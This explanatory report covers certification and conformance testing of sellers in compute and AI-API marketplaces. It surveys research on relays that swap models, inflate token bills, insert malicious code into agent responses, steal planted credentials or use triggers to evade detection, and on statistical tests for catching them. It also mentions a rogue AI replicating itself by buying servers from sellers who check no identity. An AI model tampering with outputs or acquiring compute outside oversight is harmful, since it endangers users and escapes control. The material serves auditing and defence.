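# Certification and conformance audits of providers in marketplaces for compute and APIs

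## What is provider certification, and what is it meant to prevent?

Marketplaces for computing power and AI services gather many independent sellers into one catalogue with one way of paying. The sellers offer processor time or calls to an API (application programming interface), an address where one program sends a request and gets an answer. The buyer is often a software agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task and spends its owner's money to do so. Buyers cannot inspect the goods, and certifying the sellers is one proposed remedy.

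Suppose an agent needs a few thousand answers from a particular language model. It requests the model by name through OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies may run the same model at different prices. Unless the agent's owner has set a preference, the marketplace chooses the company. Each answer comes back with a model name and a count of tokens, the word fragments in which sellers measure and bill text. All of this comes from the seller's side. The company may have run the advertised model, run a cheaper one, or bought the answer from somebody else, and the agent gets a plausible answer in each case.

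The catalogue entry gives buyers little help in checking a service. *Discover the Whole Agent Marketplace in One Call* (2026), an announcement from Circle, whose affiliates issue the digital dollar USDC, shows a sample listing for a cryptocurrency price lookup at 0.008 USDC. The listing contains the price, the seller's wallet address, a description of the service and the format of a valid request, but no field for evidence that the service matches the description. Circle also suggests that developers could have their agents pick "the cheapest healthy provider", where healthy means that the address responds. This rule favors sellers that cut costs in ways buyers can't see.

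Certification is a formal statement that a provider met a specified standard, within a specified scope and period. Someone with better access than the buyer inspects the provider, and the buyer relies on the result.

### Who takes part

A provider is a business or person that sells computing power or API access through a marketplace. The marketplace lists several providers and routes buyers, or their agents, to them. Some providers run models on their own machines. Others are relays, also called routers, which forward each request to someone else's model.

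Encryption protects the link from the buyer to the relay and the link from the relay to whoever runs the model. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the relay decrypts the request between these links, so it can read the request, rewrite it or send it to a different model. The buyer can inspect the answer and the bill but usually not what the relay passed on. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), an agent also cannot tell from outside whether it received the model provider's exact response or a substitute. When a request passes through several relays, a corrupted answer does not show which relay corrupted it.

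Certification adds three more parties. A scheme owner writes the standard and decides who may audit and certify against it. An auditor, who must be independent of the provider, examines its practices and evidence. A certifier, which may be the same firm as the auditor, issues the certificate. In young marketplaces, one company can hold most of these roles. ApyHub, an API marketplace, designed its own certification programme and runs the catalogue that displays the badges. Under its *Provider terms* (2026), it also keeps a fee from each provider's sales. Such a company has a reputation to protect, but it loses income when it turns a seller away.

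### Five kinds of rogue conduct

Rogue infrastructure is a computing or API service that breaks the terms of its sale or certificate, or that operates outside any such terms to serve forbidden uses. Unusual behaviour alone does not show that a service is rogue. A relay's answers can differ from the official model's for reasons the buyer has accepted. Wu and colleagues give the examples of a disclosed fallback model and a disclosed wrapper around each request. Certification is supposed to limit five kinds of conduct.

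1. Substitution or misdescribed hardware. Model substitution is answering some or all requests with a different model from the one sold; the hardware version is renting out an older chip under a newer one's name. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found unofficial resellers whose answers matched the statistical fingerprint of a model other than the advertised one, which is strong evidence of a swap though not proof.
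2. Altered content or stolen credentials. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, caught relays inserting malicious code into responses, and one that drained cryptocurrency using a private key the researchers had planted as bait.
3. False billing. A relay in the tests by Wu and colleagues charged for more input tokens than the official API counted for the identical request, and the buyer had no way to learn whether the relay had added hidden text or changed the count.
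4. Service to barred customers or workloads. Anthropic forbids sales of its models in regions it does not support, and the resellers that Zhang and colleagues call "shadow APIs" make a business of getting around such limits.
5. Operation with no certificate at all. Individuals who disclose no clear identity run 15 of the 17 shadow APIs in the same study, and only one of the 17 has a valid corporate registration.

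Altered content does the most damage when the buyer is an agent. A person can decline to run a suspicious command, but a coding agent executes the commands in the model's reply on the developer's machine, with the developer's permissions. A relay that edits the reply can therefore run its own commands with those permissions.

False billing can be subtler than a padded count, because the same sentence can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) describes how a provider could generate text honestly, then split some tokens into shorter ones before reporting the total, so the buyer pays more for the same words. When a model also produces hidden reasoning, the buyer pays for text that never appears on the screen.

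The barred customer may itself be an AI system running without its developer's oversight. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term autonomous replication for an AI system's ability to copy itself onto new machines, earn money and acquire computing resources without human help. Such a system could buy the machines it needs to run on. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, treats a full escape of this sort as still hypothetical, though AI agents have already broken into outside systems and out of their own containment. Some sellers operating now would not notice such a customer. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, describes Conway Cloud, a marketplace that sells servers and model access to agents with no account, identity check or human registration. Edgevana advertises physical servers to any agent with a digital wallet, also without signup. Cloudflare (2026) lets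 agents open accounts and pay for services too, but on behalf of a user. Selling to an anonymous wallet does not necessarily break any rule, but a provider that does not know who its customers are cannot refuse those the rules forbid.

Similarly, a missing certificate proves little about any one seller, since an honest new firm may not have one yet. It is on the list because a seller who intends to serve forbidden uses has good reason not to apply.

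### How a certificate could limit them

A certificate changes a provider's conduct only through five linked steps: an entry check, a conformance test, a defined scope, an audit record and a penalty. Different kinds of misconduct challenge different steps.

Before a provider is listed, the marketplace or certifier runs an entry check to establish who the provider is and whether it may sell what it offers. Zhang and colleagues' criteria for telling a documented sales channel from a shadow API would make a fair checklist: a public account of where requests go, a verifiable legal entity, a registration number, written terms, sales only in authorised regions, and company invoices instead of payments to a private individual. Most of the 17 shadow APIs would fail this check, though it only covers providers that apply. An entry check can also ask how a provider screens its own customers. *Toward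 a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that large cloud companies verify the identity of anyone seeking computing power above a set threshold, keep records of use, and refuse unverified customers. A certifier could write the same duties into a standard for smaller sellers.

A conformance test is a repeatable test of whether a service behaves as its specification requires. To check for substitution, the tester can put the same questions to a relay and to the official model and compare the answers. To check billing, the tester can compare the token counts for identical requests. To check for theft, the tester can plant a credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use and see whether anybody uses it. Every such test can err by flagging an honest provider or by missing a dishonest one. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the test flags an honest provider, and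 the power is the probability that it flags a provider that is cheating in a specified way. Power depends on the kind of cheating, so a test that reliably catches a provider swapping every answer may miss one that swaps every tenth. Some conduct leaves no trace in the answers. A relay can return perfect responses while keeping a copy of every conversation, and the tester cannot learn from them who else is buying from the relay.

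A certificate's scope is the set of systems, locations, subcontractors, properties and dates it covers. The later steps depend on it. If a certificate covers the security of a data centre but not which model runs there, a provider can substitute models and still comply fully, and a certifier that discovers the swap has no grounds to act.

When outside tests cannot detect what a provider did, the certifier needs an audit record, which is a stored trace of the provider's actions that others can check later. Examples include customer files and usage logs. Remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about which software it is running, can add stronger evidence to the record. Ordinary records are weaker because the provider writes them. *Token Inflation* (2026) examines schemes for auditing token counts and finds that the provider controls the evidence the auditor evaluates and can often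 run the audit itself before deciding what to report.

The last step is to penalize providers that break the rules. The certifier may revoke the certificate, which means withdrawing it before it expires, and the marketplace may remove the listing or withhold money. Under its contract, ApyHub may respond to inflated billing or faked traffic by suspending the provider, taking back payments already made, keeping unpaid earnings and referring fraud to the authorities. Revocation has no effect on a seller without a certificate, so certification affects that seller only if marketplaces, payment companies or buyers refuse to deal with uncertified sellers.

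### Self-declaration, outside audit and continuous testing

Existing schemes differ in where their evidence comes from. Under self-declaration, the evidence is the provider's own published description of itself. Agent Cards, the files in which operators state what an AI agent can do and who runs it, rely entirely on self-declaration. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that no third party attests to their contents, so a malicious operator "can publish any card it chooses".

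ApyHub's certified-API programme is close to this end. A certified API carries a shield icon that opens disclosures in five areas when clicked: the country where the provider stores data, how long it keeps them, which other companies process them, its privacy policy, and its compliance certifications with their start and expiry dates. Providers join by submitting these details themselves. According to *API Certification* (Dimitroulakis, 2025), ApyHub marks missing items "Not Disclosed", so a certified listing can apparently be incomplete. The compliance category includes real audit schemes, but also the GDPR, which is a European law, and OAuth 2.0, which is a protocol for granting access. The disclosures are useful to a buyer worried about where personal data go, but not to one worried about model substitution, since none of the five areas covers which model answers.

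ApyHub's contract with providers goes further than the badge. Providers warrant that everything they tell the company is true, and ApyHub agrees to test their APIs for quality and security and may audit past activity at any time. On paper, these clauses supply much of the certification chain. But the programme's description does not mention an independent auditor, and the information behind the shield icon initially comes from the provider.

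In a third-party audit, someone other than the provider examines the evidence. Four established schemes are common in this field, and they rely on outside assessors to varying degrees. PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, sets security requirements for businesses that store, process or transmit card data. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as availability and privacy. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing and authorising the cloud services that federal agencies use.

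Outside reviewers sometimes rely on evidence supplied by the applicant. For one of its app certifications, Microsoft asks developers to submit full-screen screenshots showing the web address, the logged-in user, and the date and time. Faking these takes more effort than ticking a box. Certification for AI infrastructure has begun in a similar way. In November 2025 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees the Kubernetes software for running programs across many machines, launched a conformance programme for AI workloads. *The Substitution Escrow Threshold* (2026) reports that the programme certified its first participants on reviewable evidence, with automated tests planned for 2026, and argues that claims of compatibility in AI infrastructure are multiplying faster than the evidence for them.

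Continuous testing means checking a provider repeatedly after it has been admitted. Circle's Agent Marketplace, a catalogue of more than 600 services that agents can pay per request, combines it with a manual entry check. According to Circle's *Get listed*, a seller first makes its service refuse unpaid requests and answer paid ones, and publishes a machine-readable specification. It then submits a form with its address, its payout wallet and a short description. Circle's staff review the application and screen the wallet against sanctions lists. An approved service stays in the catalogue only while it remains reachable, and Circle says it continues the sanctions screening so that blocked sellers drop out.

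These checks establish that the address responds and that the money does not go to a wallet flagged for sanctions. In its marketing, Circle calls the health check "a quality bar" and promises services that "actually work". Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026), however, state that the company does not audit the security or functionality of listed services or monitor what they return, and warn that their output may contain malicious code. Sellers warrant that their services are not fraudulent or deceptive, and Circle may remove a listing at its sole discretion, but there is no test that would show when a seller had broken that warranty. Stripe takes a similar position in its terms for a service that lets developers set up accounts with outside providers, saying that it neither controls nor guarantees those providers' services.

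OpenRouter tests more of what buyers care about, and does so on live traffic. Its *Provider routing* describes a system that tracks each provider's errors and whether its tool calls (the structured commands a model issues to other software) are well formed. Providers that do badly lose traffic, and one whose errors are far worse than its rivals' gets none until it recovers. This is a conformance test with an automatic penalty and no certificate. However, a provider could still substitute a cheaper model without losing traffic on these two measures, as long as its replies were prompt and well formed.

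## How often do providers deliver something other than what they sell?

Nobody has measured the rate for the whole market. In tests of small groups of sellers, between a quarter and a half of the services or sellers gave answers that did not match the advertised model. Theft and sabotage look rarer. In a survey of 428 relays, about 2% inserted malicious code and about 4% misused credentials. There is less evidence on rented hardware, and it comes mostly from one company's account of a fraud in 2024.

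### Answers that do not match the advertised model

Researchers flag a service when its answers differ from the genuine model's by more than chance would explain. In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services running Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, and flagged 11, according to *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of 24 services from unofficial resellers failed. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) flagged 7 of 28 services on relay platforms. Wu and colleagues counted sellers instead of individual models and flagged 9 of 20 relays.

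These samples are small, and the resellers in them were not chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues began with papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects whose code called a language model's API, 21 used an unofficial reseller. They traced the resellers' addresses through other public code and identified 17 resellers, which appear in 187 papers. They then tested three of the 17, with eight models each. One reseller failed on five models and another on two. The failure rate of 45.83% therefore describes only three popular resellers in late 2025. Four of the 17 have since closed.

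Some of the 11 failures may also be false alarms. Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, a tool that matches a service's answers to the closest model in a database. It matched the GPT-5 offered by two sellers to GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper small open model. Yet those two services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, a smaller drop than such a drastic swap should cause. In four other cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which cost-cutting does not easily explain. When the researchers tested LLMmap on services they had built themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. Fang and colleagues set the tool up differently, and it flagged 5 of 16 honest services. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce seven or eight failures.

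A flag alone does not prove that a provider swapped the model. Many sellers put their own instructions ahead of the buyer's text, which changes the wording of the answers and can make an honest service fail a test. In trials on five models, Wang and colleagues found that such instructions made two established tests flag an unchanged model 67% and 53% of the time. Their own test, which looks at which tool the model chooses to call, wrongly flagged it 7% of the time. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, likewise found that changed settings can trigger a flag when the model is the right one.

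A service can also pass an identity test and still perform poorly, so certifying only the model's identity would not catch this problem. All three resellers in Zhang and colleagues' study sold a Gemini-2.5-flash with the right fingerprint, but it scored about 37% on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, against 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money.

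The worst sellers seem to be much worse than the typical one. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten relays and classified each answer separately, 275 for each model. Their classifier recognised 97% of the official GPT-5's answers as GPT-5. Among the nine relays that sold GPT-5, the rate was 89% or more for five, and 71%, 48%, 35% and 13% for the other four. The researchers found no disclosure of such behaviour in the relays' public documents. The results cover a single period, so they don't show whether the bad relays are always bad.

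### Price and repeat tests

If sellers substitute models to save money, cheap relays should fail more often. Wu and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version answers and cheaper models tend to miss, and asked each question five times. They flagged 7 of the 10 relays that charged less than the official price and 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), so the result is only suggestive. They had also enlarged their sample after preliminary results from cheap relays.

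The flags cover very different degrees of failure. One cheap relay's Opus answered 41% of the questions correctly, against 100% for the official model. Another relay was flagged for a gap of under 6 percentage points.

Fang and colleagues compare prices more cleanly, because some platforms sell the same Claude model at both a low and a higher price. Across seven such platforms, they flagged the cheap version of Claude Opus 4.6 on five and the more expensive version on one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the counts were two for the cheap version and one for the more expensive version. Six of the seven flags in their main sample were also for these two models, which were the most expensive they tested, so swapping them saves the most. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that price did not predict how much accuracy a buyer lost, though with only 24 services they could easily have missed a moderate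 effect. Paying full price probably lowers the risk of a swap, but buyers cannot rely on it.

Results also change quickly. Wu and colleagues repeated their test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine had a flag both times, five lost theirs and two gained one. Most of the lost flags had rested on small differences that chance could explain. The other four changes were larger. At two cheap relays, Astra went from 18 and 24 points below the official model to 1 and 3 points below. At a third, Opus went from 2 points below to 21, but only because it refused many harmless questions. Another relay, which charged the official price, matched the official Astra in the first round, when a certifier would have passed it, but trailed by 25 points in the second. It then returned some answers saying that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not been awarded and other, correct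 answers to the same question, as a buyer would see if the relay sent part of its traffic to an older model.

Unflagged relays may also be cheating. When Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, their test caught it only 4% of the time.

### Billing and disregarded instructions

Most relays appear to charge what their price lists imply. Lin and colleagues calculated what each of the ten relays they tested should have charged for a batch of GPT-4o requests. Eight bills matched exactly, and the other two were 7.6% and 62.8% too high. The calculation used each relay's own token count, so it would have missed a relay that inflated the count and then applied the correct price.

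Wu and colleagues checked the relays' token counts by sending identical requests to the official API. Five of their 20 relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. For one question that the official API counted as 36 tokens, three relays reported about 4,400. A fixed surplus of this size is consistent with a long hidden instruction, but the count could also be false. The largest surplus came from a relay that seems to add a coding tool's instructions to every request. Only one of the five relays let customers read their balance through the API. It charged for the extra tokens but recorded most of them as cached input, which is cheap. Cached input made up 11 cents of a 40-cent bill for 188 Astra requests.

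Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them. One relay accounted for 24 of the 30 calls, and none of the four returned any forbidden calls in the second round. The official APIs never returned such a call. The researchers' software did not execute any of the 30 calls, but a carelessly built agent might have.

### Malicious code and stolen credentials

The largest survey, by Liu and colleagues, looked for outright attacks. They bought access to 28 relays from Shopify-hosted shops and two Chinese online marketplaces, Taobao and Xianyu, and collected another 400 free relays from public communities. Seventeen relays touched planted Amazon cloud credentials, and one more took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. One paid relay (3.6%) and eight free ones (2%) inserted malicious code, so paying offered no visible protection, although a single paid case is weak evidence.

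*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) notes that this survey counted compromised relays but did not observe the agents that receive their answers. The damage therefore depends on how much freedom those agents have. Liu and colleagues gathered some evidence on this by setting up decoy relays with weak security. Outsiders ran 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through the decoys and exposed 99 credentials. The researchers also counted 401 sessions in which the agent was already running autonomously.

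Wu and colleagues also looked for inserted code and confirmed none in 3,332 responses. Their automatic screen flagged 91 suspicious answers from the relays, but two of the researchers read each one and judged it harmless. This result is consistent with the larger survey because Wu and colleagues sent ordinary, self-contained requests for code and setup advice. They included no credentials worth stealing and did not run the tools the relays returned, so their tests would not have triggered a relay that attacks only under certain conditions. Liu and colleagues found two relays that used such triggers to evade detection.

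The two groups also tested different parts of the market. Wu and colleagues tested only relays that had an English-language site, listed prices publicly, and accepted a credit card or PayPal, whereas most of the relays in the other survey were free. A sample of 20 relays can also easily miss a rare problem. If 9 in every 428 relays insert code, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 65% of the time. Sending more requests to each of the 20 relays would not change that.

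For the same reasons, adding these results together makes no sense. The 9 in 428 refers to relays, the zero in 3,332 to responses, and the 11 in 24 to seller-model pairs. Even with a common unit, a pooled rate would mostly reflect how many free relays the researchers happened to include.

### Fake processors at io.net

In April 2024 io.net, a marketplace where owners rent out graphics processors (GPUs), found that much of its advertised supply did not exist. Its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect in a single spike, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. The people behind them hoped to receive tokens that io.net was expected to give away.

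io.net had trouble telling real machines from fake ones. According to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*, reports had put the network at more than half a million machines. io.net ran tests and counted 120,000 as verified, then discovered that the cheats had gamed this number too. It settled on about 12,000 real and active GPUs. Some of the decline may be due to genuine suppliers dropping off the network, since The Block reported that some still had to rejoin.

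All these figures come from io.net, and they don't show how many customers rented a chip that was not there. People seem to have listed fake chips to earn tokens, which required only appearing on the list. Where a listing earns money by itself, certifiers can expect people to fake whatever the entry check measures.

io.net has since added several checks. Each machine must solve a computing task before anyone can hire it, and a new one waits 12 hours after joining, according to the company's *Device Onboarding*. The task recurs every hour and can occupy the machine for up to 15 minutes, according to *Proof of Work*. io.net does not run it on a machine that a customer is using, so the results cover the time between rentals. Suppliers also deposit tokens, and *$IO Staking* states that the company may take part of the deposit if it catches a supplier faking hardware. The supplier can appeal within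 a month. These measures make a fake more expensive to maintain, which the 2024 tests evidently did not.

### Resale without permission

A seller can deliver what the listing describes and still have no right to sell it. In April 2026, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase opened Agentic Market, a storefront for services that software agents pay for one call at a time. Payments use x402, a protocol in which a server answers a request with a price and the agent pays in digital dollars. Some listings come from the company that runs the service, and others come from third parties who resell access through their own accounts with that company.

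In *Who Authorized This?*, Christopher (2026) doubts that all these resellers have permission. He examined listings for Wolfram Alpha (a calculation and reference service), Amadeus (a travel data company), and Google Flights. Wolfram Alpha's terms prohibit "resellers and aggregators". Amadeus forbids customers to resell their access and requires certification for any third-party connection. Google Flights has no public API, and the listing used data from SerpApi, a company that Google was suing for scraping its search results. None of the three had announced that it accepted x402 payments. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but Christopher did not rule out a private agreement for any of the resellers.

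A buyer cannot tell from the listing whether a service is resold. The practical risk is that the original company closes the reseller's account and the service stops without notice. An entry check could address this with fairly little effort by asking for written permission to resell. The directory for MPP, a competing payment protocol, already marks services that come directly from their original provider with a green circle.

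Other catalogues require very little of providers. *Agentic Services* says that sellers publish on Polygon's marketplace "by wrapping an existing endpoint and setting a price". Agent402's *Every tool, indexed* lists 197,674 pay-per-call services and warns that inclusion means only that its crawler found a reachable address.

Many listings have little or no real service behind them. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined a Coinbase-run catalogue with 25,163 listings that accept payment on Base, a blockchain. The listings led to 811 payment addresses, and two bulk publishers had created 77% of them. Only 249 of the addresses had ever earned ten dollars or more. The researchers sent one simple request to each of the 910 host sites behind the listings, and 474 replied with a demand for payment. The number of working sites may be higher, because some services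 do not respond to that type of request. The researchers bought nothing, so they could not check whether the working services deliver what they describe.

A buyer also cannot treat a long sales history as a substitute for certification. Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base and found that 85% went back to the payer or stayed within a group of linked wallets. Some of these may be a payment company's internal bookkeeping, but faking sales is cheap. The network fees for all the payments came to about $356,000, and the intermediaries that process the payments covered them.

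### Certified and uncertified sellers

These studies group sellers by price, popularity or model, not by certification, so they cannot show whether certified sellers cheat less. Zhang and colleagues excluded companies that document where they send requests, such as OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure, and therefore cannot compare the resellers they tested with a more transparent group. The three papers by Lin, Fang, Wu and their colleagues do not name the services they tested, so outsiders cannot look up whether the flagged relays had passed an audit.

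Zhang and colleagues saw several relays with "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages, and websites that check relays for substitution have begun to appear. Wu and colleagues read the public descriptions of two monitoring sites and found no data on how often their checks flag honest services. Without that number, a buyer cannot tell whether a badge reflects a careful test.

A direct comparison of certified and uncertified relays would need a fairly large sample. Wu and colleagues had ten relays in each price group, and a difference of 70% against 20% was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A study of ten certified and ten uncertified relays could find an equally large difference and still be inconclusive.

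## How does a conformance test catch a cheating provider?

A conformance test compares a service's behaviour with something the tester already knows. Interface tests compare its replies with a written specification, and hardware tests check that a rented machine exists and performs as it should. Identity tests check whether the answers could have come from the advertised model. These are the hardest to build because honest providers' answers vary too. A test published in October 2026 catches most providers that use another model for one answer in ten, and it costs less than 16 cents in API charges. Under some conditions, though, it almost never detects a substitute that is closely related to the advertised model.

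### Interface tests

Many companies sell their own version of the Kubernetes software, and customers who switch versions need the same commands to work on both. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) therefore lets a vendor use the "Certified Kubernetes" mark only if its product passes a fixed set of tests. More than 90 products have the mark, according to CNCF's *Certified Kubernetes Software Conformance*.

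Vendors run the tests themselves. A run takes an hour or more, and CNCF's instructions don't allow any test to be skipped. The vendor submits the logs with a description of how to reproduce them. Software checks that every required test is present and passed, a reviewer accepts the submission, and the results become public. A vendor could doctor its logs, but any customer can run the same open-source tests, and vendors may not prevent this under CNCF's terms. If a customer's run fails, the vendor has 30 days from written notice to pass again or lose the mark.

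The certificate also applies to only one version of Kubernetes and expires 12 months after that version's release or nine months after the next version's, whichever is later. Vendors stay certified by passing the tests for newer versions. In *Your v1.27 Certified Kubernetes Expires May 15, 2024*, Waggoner, who managed the programme, told one project that it had to certify version 1.28 or higher by that date.

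The foundation's newer programme for AI workloads is less strict. CNCF (2026) reported in March that the programme had grown from 18 certified platforms to 31 since November, but that vendors were still assessing themselves. Neither programme tests which AI model a company runs on its certified platform.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has built something similar for model APIs, called the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, the numbers that define a trained model, so other companies can host them. It built the verifier after users complained of odd benchmark scores. Moonshot traced many of the complaints to wrong settings, but it also found that other companies' versions of Kimi often performed differently from its own, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The first of the verifier's six checks sends settings that Kimi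 does not allow, which a correct service should reject, as EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes. The others cover reading text in images, harder visual questions, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. A full run took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests tool calls by replaying a fixed set of prompts and comparing the replies with Moonshot's own. In its results for November 15, 2025, all 1,703 tool calls from the hosting company Fireworks were correctly formed, against about 87% of the 2,108 from Parasail. But vLLM, a free program for running models, also scored about 87%, and nobody had a motive to cheat there. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer traced problems with earlier Kimi models to the template that formats a conversation before the model reads it. A low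 score is therefore weak evidence of fraud, but it is good evidence of a faulty service, and a certifier may reasonably refuse a certificate for that alone.

### Hardware tests

The simplest hardware test is to try to rent what the listing offers. Reviewers at SemiAnalysis, a research firm, did this for ClusterMAX, its rating of companies that rent out GPUs. One of the services they tried was Akash, a marketplace with what they called "a supposed 64 active providers". In *Akash Network*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that they could not get an H100 or H200, two of Nvidia's data-centre chips. They then requested a 4090, a consumer chip, and gave up after a few hours without a bid. They rated Akash "Underperforming", though they thought it could improve quickly if it fixed some critical issues.

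A certifier can catch listings for machines that don't exist by trying to rent them, but it cannot tell from one failed attempt whether a machine is fake or busy. It would need to try several times, on different days, before concluding that the machine did not exist. It would also need to run a demanding task on any machine it rented, to check that the chip was the advertised one.

For *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), SemiAnalysis rated 84 providers on ten criteria, which cover much more than availability, and interviewed more than 140 users. Only 37 of the 85 providers in the firm's *GPU Cloud Reviews* reached Bronze or better, and Bronze is the lowest tier that the firm directly recommends.

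The ratings are less useful as evidence about a particular machine. SemiAnalysis did its testing in August and September 2025 and did not publish the next edition until April 2026. A provider can replace a lot of hardware in seven months, and the next customer may get a different machine from the one the reviewers used. Some ratings may also rest on customer feedback alone, since SemiAnalysis said that for the first edition it had "independently tested and/or collected customer feedback".

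### Simple ways to identify a model

Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this and several other simple checks. It found that a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often changes the reply, and that even models without such an instruction rarely state their own size correctly.

Exam scores do little to reveal quantization, a common way to save money by storing a model's weights with fewer digits. An 8-bit version of Llama-3-70B scored 77.84% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 78.17% for the original. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell quantized models' text from the originals'. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance, although earlier research had used the same method to tell apart models from different families with about 98%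 accuracy.

Even with randomness switched off, an honest provider's answers may not match the genuine model's word for word. Cai and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts by comparing API services with their own copies of two small open models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A tester therefore has to decide how much difference to allow.

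### Identity as a hypothesis test

A conformance test starts from the null hypothesis that the provider is honest. The tester calculates a number from the provider's answers and sets a threshold based on how large that number could get by chance if the provider were honest. If the number exceeds the threshold, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and flags the provider. The test has a false-alarm rate of 5% if honest providers exceed the threshold 5% of the time.

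Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this to language models. The tester sends the same prompts to the provider and to a genuine copy of the model, collects about ten answers to each from both, and counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt agree. The test statistic is called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (average agreement among genuine answers) + (average agreement among the provider's answers) − 2 × (average agreement between the two groups)

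If the same model wrote both groups of answers, answers agree about as often between the groups as within them, and the MMD is close to zero. The tester learns how large the MMD can get by chance by repeating the calculation on two groups that both come from the genuine copy. In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and hidden watermarks. When Gao and colleagues replaced one model with another, the test detected the swap every time, except between certain Llama models, where power was about 75%.

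These simulations compare the provider with a single genuine copy, so any difference counts against the provider. But real providers differ for many legitimate reasons. They choose different temperatures, which control how readily a model picks less likely words. Some discourage the model from repeating itself, add default instructions, or exclude very unlikely words. Their software and numerical precision also differ, and they often document none of this.

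Even trivial differences can cause a false alarm. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that the MMD test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face, a large model-hosting site, in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. With the space restored, the test flagged the model 21% of the time.

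The null hypothesis therefore has to be composite, meaning that it covers every acceptable configuration of the model, not just the tester's own. The tester asks whether any of these configurations could have produced the provider's answers. Gao and colleagues took a first step in this direction when they audited commercial services. They accepted two levels of numerical precision and flagged a service only if it differed from both. Accepting more configurations protects more honest providers, but it also makes it easier for dishonest ones to pass.

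The rank-based uniformity test, proposed by Zhu and colleagues, needs only one answer per prompt from the provider. The tester uses their own copy of the model to generate 100 answers to the same prompt. They score each answer, including the provider's, by how unlikely its words are under the model, then rank the provider's answer against the 100. If the provider runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks from many prompts should spread evenly. Bunched ranks suggest a different model. Averaged over substitution rates from 0 to 100%, the test's power was 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit versions of three models, but only 0.05 to 0.13 against 8-bit versions.

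### How API-TAIL works

Partial substitution is harder to catch. If a provider uses a substitute model for one answer in ten, the average barely changes, and an honest provider with an unusual temperature setting may look more suspicious. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out from the rest. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that uses this difference to detect partial substitution.

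The tester sends 200 prompts and receives one answer to each. It then runs each answer through its own copy of the advertised model, which gives a probability for every possible next token at each point. The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. A token with a 50% chance has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with a 1% chance has about 4.6.

High surprisal alone does not mean much, because some text is hard to predict whoever writes it. The next word after "The capital of France is" is nearly certain, while the next word after "My favourite colour is" is not. The test therefore subtracts the surprisal that the model would expect at each point and adds up what is left over the whole answer. This total is S(T), where T is the temperature that the tester assumes. V(T) is the variance that the model would expect in the total. The score is

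z(T) = S(T) / √V(T)

Suppose an answer's total surprisal is 12 above the expected level and the variance V(T) is 9. The standard deviation is 3, so the answer's score is 12/3 = 4 standard deviations above the expected level. If the advertised model wrote the answer at temperature T, the score should roughly follow a standard normal distribution and exceed 3 about once in 740 answers.

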